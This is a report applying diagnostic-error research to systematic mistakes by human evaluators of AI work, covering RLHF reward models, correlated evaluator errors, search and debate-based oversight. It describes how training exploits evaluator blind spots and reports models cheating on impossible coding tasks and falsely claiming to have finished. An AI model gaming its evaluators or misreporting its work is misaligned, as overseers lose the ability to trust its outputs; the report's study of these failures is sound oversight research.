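# What diagnostic error research predicts about systematic mistakes by human AI evaluators

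## Evaluating an AI system's work as a form of diagnosis

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. Some read two chatbot answers and mark the better one. Others score single answers, look for bugs in model-written code, or check logs of an AI agent's actions for signs of harm. In this report, an *evaluator* is anyone who does this work, and a *fault* is a real defect in what they judge, such as a false claim, a bug or a harmful step.

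Evaluating an AI system's work resembles diagnosing a patient from a scan or case history. Evaluators and doctors both have to decide from limited evidence, and usually in limited time, whether something is wrong, and both can be mistaken without ever finding out. Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how often doctors err and what helps, while research on evaluators is recent and patchy. If the two jobs are alike in the relevant ways, the medical findings suggest which errors to expect from evaluators and which remedies are likely to work poorly. These predictions still need to be tested on evaluators.

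### How a judgement becomes a training signal

A doctor's mistake mostly affects one patient, but an evaluator's can spread because developers use the evaluator's judgements to train the system that produced the outputs. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its stages.

Developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on good example responses, so that it follows instructions. Then they collect several responses to the same prompt and ask evaluators which is better, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In an example from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder that political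 positions change. The evaluator chose the second response. The dataset records the choice but not the reason for it, which could be the up-to-date name, the greater length, the polite caveat or some combination of these.

Next, developers fit a *reward model*, a model that learns from the evaluators' judgements to predict how they would score a response. It gives each response a number r, and the standard assumption ties these numbers to the evaluators' choices as follows:

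P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible.

In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them in place of the evaluators, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

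This procedure does not separate evaluators' errors from their good judgement. If evaluators tend to prefer the more confident of two wrong answers, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores. Liu and colleagues also point out that comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the predicted choices. When an evaluator compares two faulty answers, the reward model therefore learns which one the evaluator preferred, but not that both were bad.

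Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they use the same human choices. People also exercise judgement outside this procedure when they select training data, audit AI systems and oversee them while they work, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body).

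### What counts as a diagnostic error

Medicine has no single agreed definition of diagnostic error. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an influential report from the US National Academies, reviews the competing definitions and proposes its own, which is a failure to "establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. This definition depends on the outcome, so a wrong or late explanation counts as an error even if nobody could have done better.

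Other researchers look at the process and define an error as a missed opportunity, meaning that someone could have acted differently on the evidence available at the time and reached the right diagnosis sooner. By this definition, a disease that presents in a very unusual way may be misdiagnosed without anyone having made an error.

Both ideas apply to evaluators, but for different purposes. Suppose an evaluator approves a program with a security hole that no one could have spotted by reading it. The outcome matters for training, because the reward model learns from the approval whether or not the evaluator could have caught the flaw. When choosing a remedy, the process matters more. A checklist will not help an evaluator find a flaw that the evidence on the screen does not reveal, but better tools might.

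### How medicine measures its errors

Counting diagnostic errors requires establishing what was wrong with the patient. Researchers do this in several ways, and their numbers differ partly because each method detects different errors.

One way to find diagnostic errors is to follow patients up. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examined 302,837 emergency hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 and over, each for one of ten dangerous conditions such as stroke or heart attack. In 4.5% of cases, an emergency department had seen the patient in the previous nine days and sent them home. Some of those visits must have been unrelated to the later illness, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which comparable people had made such a visit in the nine days before a random date, which was 1.2%, and arrived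 at an error rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess. With a thirty-day window, the overall rate rises to 5.3%. These are potential errors, since the researchers worked from insurance claims and had no medical records to confirm them.

In expert review, doctors look for diagnostic errors in patients' records. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had two internists independently read the files of 347 randomly ordered patients from five Swiss hospitals, and senior colleagues settled disagreements. They found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15%. The two internists had agreed in 86% of cases, but nearly all of that agreement was that there was no error. They had both found an error in only 18 patients, so most of the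 errors in the final count were initially missed by at least one of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.43. A similar review in English general practice, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, reported a rate of 4.3% in 2,057 consultations, with a higher kappa of 0.63.

Autopsies give a more reliable answer, but for fewer people. Pathologists compare their findings with the doctors' diagnosis and class a discrepancy as major if the doctors missed an important disease. According to the National Academies, about a quarter of autopsies reveal a major error, and about a tenth reveal one that might have affected the patient's outcome. Doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when they are unsure of the diagnosis, however, which raises these figures. The rate also depends on which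 autopsies are counted. *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026), a South African study, reports a rate of 19.1%, or 51 major discrepancies out of all 267 autopsies in the period. That total includes autopsies whose records were too incomplete for a comparison, so the true rate is probably higher.

Finally, researchers can train healthy people to act out an illness and send them to doctors who do not know which patients are actors. The researchers then know the right diagnosis for certain, but only for the illnesses they chose to have acted out. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a Chinese study of online consultations, used ten non-medical students who rehearsed their scripts for a week, and no doctor voiced any suspicion. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* used actors who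 described the symptoms of diabetes to clinicians in rural China. Of the visits that ended with a diagnosis, 80% ended with the right one (66% in village clinics and 94% in the larger township health centres). The clinicians covered about 5 of the 29 recommended questions and examinations on average, so a poor process can still produce a good outcome when the disease is common and the signs are plain.

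### The correspondence

The AI system's output corresponds to the patient, and a fault in it corresponds to the disease. The evaluator's checks, such as reading closely, running the code or looking up a source, correspond to medical tests. Each takes time or effort and can mislead. What happens after approval, such as the program crashing or a user discovering that a cited article does not exist, corresponds to follow-up.

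Medicine's ways of measuring error also have counterparts in AI evaluation. For expert review, a developer can ask specialists to re-examine a sample of outputs. The developer can also mix in *known-answer items*, outputs whose correct judgement is already established, which serve the same purpose as the actor with diabetes. Follow-up varies far more than it does in medicine. It may take seconds for code with good tests, but it hardly exists for other work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), another AISI paper, considers research that concludes an advanced AI system is safe to release. If that conclusion is wrong, people may find out only by releasing the system, and by then the damage could be very large.

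Once it is known which outputs are faulty, an evaluator's record fits into a table of four counts. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs contain a fault, so the *prevalence* is 10%.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reports a fault | 70 caught | 45 false alarms | 115 |
| Evaluator reports nothing | 30 misses | 855 rightly passed | 885 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

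A *miss* is a fault the evaluator fails to report, and a *false alarm* is a report of a fault that doesn't exist. This evaluator misses 30% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound outputs. Their overall accuracy is 92.5%, only slightly better than the 90% they would get by approving everything unread.

Suppose the developer now asks the evaluator to be stricter and to report anything suspicious. The evaluator might catch 85 faults where it was 70 before, with false alarms rising from 45 to about 116. Nothing about the evaluator's eye has improved. What has moved is the *threshold*, the amount of evidence that the evaluator requires before reporting a fault. An evaluator who caught 85 faults with the same 45 false alarms would be better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, and this ability is called *discrimination*. Psychologists often measure it as

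d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound outputs with a false alarm)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example d′ is about 2.2 both before and after the instruction to be strict, and about 2.7 for the better evaluator. The distinction matters for remedies, because an intervention that only shifts the threshold buys fewer misses with more false alarms. A study that counts one kind of error cannot reveal the trade. The emergency-department figures above are of this sort: they count patients whom doctors wrongly sent home and are silent about patients whom doctors admitted for nothing.

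Some real cases fall into two of the four cells at once. In two of the South African autopsies, the doctors had diagnosed a blood clot in the lung, but the pathologists found a ruptured uterus. Each case was both a miss and a false alarm. Evaluators can also make both errors when they object to a correct step in a proof and overlook the broken one.

### Where the comparison is weak

The most serious mismatch is that evaluators' misses affect later outputs, whereas radiologists' misses don't affect what later tumours look like. When an evaluator misses a fault in a response, the response gets a good score, and training then makes similar responses more common. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left in AI-written research will therefore concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They attribute this to *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard training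 searches for outputs that score well. They support this claim with an argument rather than an experiment, and they grant that many errors of current models are still relatively easy to catch, but the mechanism seems sound.

The cases doctors miss can also differ systematically from the ones they catch. Lin and colleagues found that patients with bleeding in the brain were less likely to die if an emergency department had earlier sent them home, presumably because mild bleeds are easier to overlook. But missing these bleeds doesn't make future ones harder to detect, so a hospital can measure its miss rate and expect it to hold for a while. A miss rate for evaluators, measured on one model's outputs, may be out of date once the model has trained on those evaluators' approvals. This is a reason to apply medicine's patterns of error to AI evaluation, but not its error rates.

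Medical students learn a fairly stable catalogue of diseases, but evaluators of AI work can also face unfamiliar kinds of faults. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones. In their example, a research agent writes a test for whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see it. Reviewers are unlikely to look for this mistake because a human researcher is unlikely to make it.

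The tasks can also differ in form. Much of the medical evidence concerns people who search one image or case for something wrong, whereas many AI evaluators compare two outputs, and their characteristic error is to prefer the worse one. Overlooking a fault can reverse the label in the training data if that fault was the only thing that made an output worse, but it has no effect if the output would have lost the comparison anyway. The medical findings should therefore apply most directly to evaluators who audit code or agents' actions, and more loosely to those who choose between two outputs.

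Evaluation also differs from diagnosis in who has the expertise. A specialist usually knows more about the disease than anyone else in the room, and a disease doesn't produce explanations that could persuade the doctor. An evaluator may be judging a system that knows the subject better than they do and argues well. The evaluator is then like a patient deciding whether a doctor's explanation is right, and studies of doctors provide little evidence about how people make that judgment.

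Some tasks have no settled answer. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. If two evaluators disagree about which of two poems is better, it is not clear that either has made an error, and the four-cell table has no columns for their judgments. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, as the kappa of 0.43 among the Swiss reviewers suggests, but most people would accept that the patient either did or did not have the infection.

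### How AISI states the problem

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, discusses this problem under the heading "Systematic human error". AI models depend on human judgements for their training, but people have limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. AISI asks how to design the evaluation process to minimise the harm these flaws do.

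The agenda describes a situation in which a model produces text, code or actions whose quality can in principle be determined, though perhaps not immediately. One or more people state which outputs they prefer, and may also state how confident they are. Other AI systems may help them, but the model has more knowledge of the task than either the people or these assistants. The people's judgements then shape the model. AISI treats getting good outputs from this arrangement as a problem of *mechanism design*, the study of rules that produce good collective results from imperfect participants.

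AISI's definition of the problem thus includes evaluators' lack of expertise, a weak point of the comparison with medicine, but excludes tasks without a right answer. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris and colleagues) takes a broader view and lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify the work. Diagnostic research is most relevant to judgement and attention, somewhat relevant to verification, and almost irrelevant to contested values.

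Several of AISI's more specific questions are familiar from the medical literature. They include whether it helps to give more weight to more confident evaluators, whether several evaluators should pool their judgements or talk before deciding, and whether people ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it slavishly. Radiologists have run trials on similar questions, with second readers and with software that marks suspicious spots. Evidence on evaluators is harder to find. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, asks what human feedback signals measure and notes that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of judgement to the evaluation of open-ended text.

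The word "systematic" in AISI's heading matters because averaging over many evaluators tends to cancel out one evaluator's slip, but an error that most evaluators make on the same output remains, and the reward model learns it.

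## Which evaluator errors training can exploit

Some evaluator errors harm training more than others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use short algebra to separate the harmful errors from the rest. They wrote it for panels of AI judges, models that score other models' work, but most of it applies to any evaluator's scores. The exception is a bound on the effects of search, which relies on an assumption that human evaluators may not meet.

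### The parts of a score

An evaluator's score for an output has three parts:

score = true quality + offset + error

The offset is the same for every response to a given prompt. A lenient evaluator might add a point to every score. The error depends on the response and can be positive or negative.

In the invented example below, three evaluators score two answers to a history question out of ten. Answer A is correct but plain, while answer B has a polished layout and a wrong date. Evaluator 1 is a point too lenient and evaluator 2 a point too strict. All three overrate B by three points because of its polish, and they also make some half-point slips.

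| | True quality | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, plain | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| B: wrong date, polished | 5 | 9.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |

Evaluator 1's leniency doesn't affect which answer wins, because it raises both scores equally. It could matter in an audit where outputs pass or fail at a fixed score, since lenient evaluators pass more faulty outputs. It could also matter if evaluator 1 scored only A and evaluator 2 scored only B, because only A would then benefit from the leniency. Developers can avoid this by having the same people score both answers, or they can assign outputs to evaluators at random, which turns leniency into noise.

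The half-point slips are *independent errors*, which are specific to one evaluator or one occasion. They cancel exactly in this table, but in general they only tend to cancel, and do so more completely as the number of evaluators grows. The three-point bonus for polish is a *shared error*, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The panel gives B an 8 although its true quality is 5, and a reward model fitted to many scores like these would learn to score polish above a correct date.

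### How much averaging removes

Real errors are rarely either fully independent or fully shared. Suppose J evaluators score every output, each evaluator's errors have variance s², and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is r. The panel's error is the sum of J individual errors divided by J. Its variance therefore has J terms of size s², one per evaluator, and J(J − 1) terms of size rs², one per ordered pair of evaluators, all divided by J²:

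v = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

If r is 0, the variance is s²/J, and the developer can make it as small as they like by hiring more evaluators. If r is 1, the variance stays at s² however many evaluators there are. For values of r between 0 and 1, the variance falls towards rs² as J grows.

Another way to express this is to ask how many fully independent evaluators would do as well as the panel. The answer is

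effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Survey statisticians have long used the same correction, since interviewing ten people from one village reveals less about a country than interviewing ten from different places. With ten evaluators and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred evaluators would raise it to about 3.26, and it can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many are added.

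The 0.3 correlation is only an illustration. The section on second evaluators gives correlations measured between human readers. For AI judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models from three model families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation a little over 0.5. They also cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

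Evaluators who compare outputs instead of scoring them produce the same pattern. Suppose 90% of evaluators would prefer the better of two answers if they never slipped, and random slips then reverse a fifth of all choices. The better answer still wins 74% of the time. A reward model trained on enough such choices would understate the gap between the answers but rank them correctly. If a shared error makes most evaluators prefer the worse answer, training on more comparisons only reinforces the wrong ranking. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this difference in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. They expect random errors by human judges to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

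### How search finds overrated outputs

A small error in the panel's average score can still matter when outputs are selected for high scores. The simplest way to do this is to generate K outputs for a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. That output is likely to be good, but it is also likely to be overrated by the panel, since quality and overrating both raise the score.

Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on this effect. Leaving aside the constant offset, the winner's average score exceeds its true quality by at most

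√(2v log K)

on average, where log is the natural logarithm. The winner cannot be more overrated than the most overrated of the K outputs, so it is enough to limit the largest of K errors. For any positive number t, the exponential e^(t × largest error) is no bigger than the sum of e^(t × error) over all K outputs. The proof assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v, and this keeps the expected value of each term in the sum below e^(t²v/2). It follows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This expression is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), and substituting that value gives the limit.

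With s = 1 and K = 1,000, so that the units are one evaluator's typical error, the limits are as follows.

| Panel | Variance v | Effective number | Limit on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1 | 1 | 3.72 |
| Ten evaluators, r = 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 2.26 |
| Unlimited evaluators, r = 0.3 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 2.04 |
| Ten evaluators, r = 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.18 |

Making ten evaluators' errors independent would therefore lower the limit far more than adding any number of evaluators who err in the same way. The limit rises slowly with the amount of search. For the ten correlated evaluators, searching a million outputs instead of 1,000 raises it from 2.26 to 3.20.

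These are upper limits, and the actual overrating may be much lower. Suppose true quality varies as much as one evaluator's errors do, and both follow a bell curve. The best-scoring of 1,000 outputs is then overrated by about 1.0 for the ten correlated evaluators, 0.85 for the unlimited panel and 0.3 for the ten independent ones. Afrin and Shihab simulated such cases for 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and K, and the overrating never exceeded 56% of the limit.

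The assumption about extreme errors is harder to defend for people. Most evaluators might judge most outputs fairly well but be badly wrong about a rare kind, such as a fluent proof with one false step. Such errors are more extreme than a bell curve allows, and a long enough search will find them. The proof of the limit also requires the errors to stay within the assumed range as the search reacts to earlier scores, which Afrin and Shihab note can fail when a model keeps changing in response to its evaluators. The limit is therefore most useful for showing how correlation and search interact, and the figures in the table are not forecasts for human panels.

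Searching for the highest-scoring output can also select one that evaluators overrated through independent errors, but a new panel would give it a lower score. If the errors are shared, a new panel will repeat them. Training on many judgements has a similar effect, because a shared preference for polish keeps recurring across similar outputs, while one evaluator's chance error seldom does.

Afrin and Shihab also tested search on real outputs. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. On the 120 problems reserved for the final test, at least one of the 32 answers was correct about 37% of the time, but the answer with the highest average score was correct only 10% of the time. Averaging helped slightly. Compared with using a single reward model, it selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and led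 to less overrating of the selected answer. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were no better than the plain average for selecting correct answers. Only 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so this was a hard test for the reward models.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared error

A developer cannot detect a shared error by looking at how often evaluators disagree, because people who make the same error agree with each other. All three evaluators in the first table prefer B, and their scores would be the same if B deserved an 8 and its polish had misled nobody. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general. For each output, we can add any amount to its true quality and subtract the same amount from every evaluator's error without changing the scores, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish a shared error from a real difference in quality.

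Disagreement can even be misleading, because it can fall as the panel becomes less reliable. If evaluators have the same offset, the expected spread of their scores around the panel's average is s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J. For ten evaluators with s = 1, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.3 reduces this spread from 0.9 to 0.63 but increases the variance of the panel's error from 0.1 to 0.37. A developer who discards every output on which evaluators disagree could therefore keep the ones they are all confidently wrong about.

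Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence of quality. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests estimating evaluators' bias from items with known answers and using the estimate to correct new feedback. But developers can write such items only for questions that someone can settle. Buhl and colleagues propose checking human judges against the truth in fields such as mathematics, but point out that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answer. In those fields, developers can look for known biases, but unknown ones may remain.

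If a developer treats one expert's opinion as the truth, every mistake by the expert looks like a mistake shared by all the evaluators. Afrin and Shihab measured their reward models against another model, so their panel of four may be worth more than 1.5 judges. A second reference can remove this distortion if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but good references are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two AI judges from different families as stand-ins for true quality, and the judges' scores were negatively correlated (−0.21) on open-ended prompts.

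Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they assess a diagnostic test without a perfect test to compare it with. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated patients who each took five tests. One resembled a laboratory culture, which rarely gives a false positive but missed 35% of infections in the simulation. The other four resembled blood tests that work in similar ways and so tend to err on the same patients. When the researchers treated the culture as perfect, they underestimated by at least 10% how often the blood tests correctly cleared healthy people, because a blood test that detected an infection the culture had missed was counted as a false positive. An evaluator who notices a fault that the reference expert overlooked would likewise be marked wrong.

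Keddie and colleagues also found that assuming independent errors gave biased estimates of accuracy when the tests shared errors. Allowing for shared errors is better, but the data may not contain enough information to estimate them. Three yes-or-no tests sort patients into eight patterns of results, which provide seven independent frequencies. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: how common the disease is, how often each test detects it, and how often each test clears a healthy person. Any term for shared errors adds an eighth unknown. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) ran into this problem in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. Once they allowed for dependence between tests, their data no longer determined a single answer.

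### When training chooses the questions

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explains why errors that evaluators share can matter even if they occur on very few questions. Irving works at AISI on *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute to a smaller point, and the person judges only the last one.

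Irving assumes that humans answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. This is ambiguous, because the fraction could be measured over the questions people normally encounter, which Irving calls the natural distribution, or over the questions that reach the judge after the debaters have learned to play well, which is the induced distribution. The two could be very different, because trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, almost all of which humans answer wrongly. Humans could then be right on 99% of the questions they normally encounter and wrong on most of the questions they judge in training.

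The severity of this problem depends on how much training concentrates on particular questions. If no question comes up more than c times as often in training as it does naturally, humans err on at most cε of the training questions. If ε is 1%, a tenfold concentration could produce errors on up to 10% of them, and at a hundredfold concentration the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the error rate.

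The same thing can happen without a debate. When evaluators score single outputs, each output is in effect a question about its quality, so a model that changes its outputs also changes the questions. The usual training procedure rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model. Its ideal result multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. λ increases as the developer weakens the penalty. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw that earns two extra points from evaluators, and all other answers score the same. Flawed answers then make up about 7% of the total at λ = 1, 36% at λ = 2 and 80% at λ = 3.

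*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), an unfinished working paper, derives the general rule that, under this kind of reweighting, the share of cases with biased feedback grows with λ as long as those cases score higher than the rest. If evaluators' bias lowers the scores of the affected outputs, training moves away from them instead. This is also harmful when those outputs are good, but it doesn't make hidden faults common in the model's work.

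Irving proposes a partial defence for debate. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the distribution. A frozen copy of Bob decides which questions to overwrite, to keep the choices consistent, and the developer samples questions to check that the copy stays within this limit. With ideal players, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. Irving acknowledges that the defence still depends on choosing the right distribution and on humans erring no more than ε of the time within it.

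Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, asked in a comment how anyone would decide what ε is. Experiments can't measure it without known correct answers to compare with the human ones, and many of the questions a developer would want humans to judge have none. Dai also doubted that many true statements would have arguments robust enough to win. If a debate is about one particular program, the relevant human answers may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and Bob could overwrite all of them.

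Irving replies to the first objection with two options. The first is to compare ordinary answers with answers from larger teams that have more expertise and time. In some cases the larger teams are more accurate, so the comparison gives some information about ε, but it also requires knowing the distribution of questions, which Irving concedes is hard. The second is for the developer to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving says this option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

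Dai's objection seems largely right. More expertise and time can reveal errors that come from haste or ignorance, but not the most worrying errors, which experts share with everyone else. The second option does not estimate human error at all. Buhl and colleagues also ask what level of systematic error would be low enough, which even an accurate estimate would not answer.

### Which faults remain after training

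Bowkis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI-written safety research. They start with tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so approval is weak evidence of correctness. Training on approval discourages only the errors that raters notice. The people who review the finished work are likely to share the raters' blind spots, so the remaining errors are the ones they are least likely to catch.

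Training on approval can raise reviewers' miss rate even as it improves the work. Suppose a model's work contains 90 plain faults and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the plain faults and 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 18 of the 100. If training then removes each kind of fault in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 9 plain and 9 subtle faults remain. At the same catch rates, reviewers miss about 9 of these 18. Both the total number of faults and the number missed have fallen, but the miss rate has risen from 18% to 50%. A developer who still relied on the old rate would expect about 3 missed faults instead of 9.

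In this example, training only filters out faults, but it makes subtle faults more common when a faulty output scores higher than any sound output the model could produce. This is most likely on tasks that are too hard for the model, where a false report of success may score better than an honest report of failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models do produce such outputs, but not that human approval taught them to. The next section describes a direct test of the effect of human feedback, in which training made a model's errors harder for people to catch.

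The volume of AI-written work makes the problem worse, because reviewers who must review a lot of it quickly will miss more, and a large number of papers can look like stronger evidence than it is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, they can all be wrong. The formula for the effective number of evaluators applies to these papers too, and a reader would again need to know how strongly their errors are correlated.

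### Four conditions for an exploitable error

The arguments above suggest a test for the error patterns in the following sections. The test is this report's own synthesis, and none of the works discussed here states it in this form. An error is *exploitable*, meaning that training can raise scores through it without raising quality, if it meets four conditions:

1. The evaluators share it.
2. It varies with the output.
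3. A model can produce the feature that triggers it.
4. No later check corrects it.

Whether evaluators share an error depends on who supplies the training judgements. If a single person rates all of a model's legal answers, that person's stable quirks affect every score, and training can exploit them even if nobody else has them. Adding evaluators with different quirks would help a great deal with those quirks, but much less with an error that most people make.

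Strictness towards one style of writing meets the second condition because the model can change its style, but general strictness does not, because it affects all responses to a prompt alike.

The third condition excludes many errors that come from the evaluator's circumstances. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* notes that people may judge the same item differently at different stages of a session or after seeing different items before it. A model usually can't choose when an evaluator reads its answer, and developers can randomise the order. But it does control the answer's length, layout and tone, and where each claim appears. Training reinforces whatever features accompany high scores, so the model doesn't have to intend to exploit the evaluator's errors.

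Medical research can provide evidence on the first two conditions by showing whether doctors make the same errors and on which cases. It provides little evidence on the third, because diseases do not learn from doctors' mistakes. Evidence that a model could trigger each medical error pattern has to come from research on AI.

The fourth condition depends on when the check happens and where its result goes. If a developer runs tests on code before the reward model learns from an evaluator's approval, the test results can be used to correct the score. A bug report from a user a year later can still help improve the next model, but it comes too late for decisions people have already based on the faulty code. Most 19th-century physicists accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity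 in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that a field can recover from an error that nearly all its experts share. But recovery requires that the field can tolerate being wrong in the meantime, and they doubt that this holds for decisions about releasing very advanced AI.

Checks may also have to change as the model does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, trained language models on writing and role-play, with AI judges providing the scores. Every five training steps, another AI system looked for signs that the scoring had stopped working and revised it if a revision did better on recent outputs. This produced better final work than fixed scoring rules did, and fewer outputs that scored highly without doing what the task required. In one example, a response contained unsupported statistics. Adding a criterion about evidence could still leave its score high, because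 it was only one part of a general rating. A specific penalty for the flaw was more effective. A check can therefore detect a fault and still not correct the error, if the fault lowers the score by less than the output's other features raise it.

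## Judging by prominent features instead of informative ones

Doctors are right to look for chest pain, the best-known sign of a heart attack, but they can give it too much weight and neglect less prominent facts that also help predict one, such as old laboratory results. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) measured this error in a large hospital. Its method matters for AI evaluation because it shows that an algorithm can learn where doctors go wrong.

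### How an algorithm found doctors' errors

The study covers 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery on 2.9% of visits, either by monitoring the patient's heart under exertion or by passing an instrument into the arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent or a bypass operation, which happened after 14.6% of tests.

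The researchers trained an algorithm to predict which tests would be positive from 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, including age, past diagnoses, old laboratory results and the main symptom. They then tried it on patients it had not been trained on. Among tested patients, 1% of tests were positive in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. Doctors were therefore testing many people who had little to gain. Testing as a whole looked worthwhile at about $90,000 per year of life saved, but about 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for good value.

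Patients whom doctors did not test are harder to study, because nobody knows what the test would have found. A doctor may have been right not to test a patient with a high predicted risk, because doctors had information that the algorithm did not have, such as how ill the patient looked and the results of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). If the algorithm's predictions were correct, testing the high-risk untested patients would have revealed 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as doctors had found, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. When they added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell in 97.5% of cases.

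They therefore counted heart attacks diagnosed late, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths among the untested patients over the next 30 days. The overall rate of these events was 1.1%, below the 2% risk at which guidelines recommend considering a test. But among untested patients whose predicted risk matched the top tenth of tested patients, the rate was 15.6%, and 3.3% died. This was a small group, about one in 700 of the untested.

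To check whether doctors had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail to treat, Mullainathan and Obermeyer set aside everyone who had received an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the remaining high-risk patients, 4.3% still had an adverse event. They also compared shifts, since doctors test more on some shifts than others and patients can't choose their shift. The shift made no detectable difference to the average patient's health. But for patients whose predicted risk matched the top fifth of tested patients, arriving on one of the highest-testing shifts reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. None of these checks is conclusive alone, but together they make a good case that doctors were overlooking people they should have tested.

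### Which features doctors overweighted

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then built models of increasing complexity and measured how well each predicted test results and doctors' decisions to test. The best model of test results used 224 facts, while the best model of doctors' decisions used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped to predict results but not decisions, so doctors seem to have ignored it. They gave roughly the right weight to most of the 49 facts.

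Chest pain was an exception. Doctors tested patients who reported it 16 percentage points more often than other patients with the same predicted risk. They also overweighted symptoms in general and, to a lesser extent, demographics such as age, but underweighted past laboratory results and vital signs.

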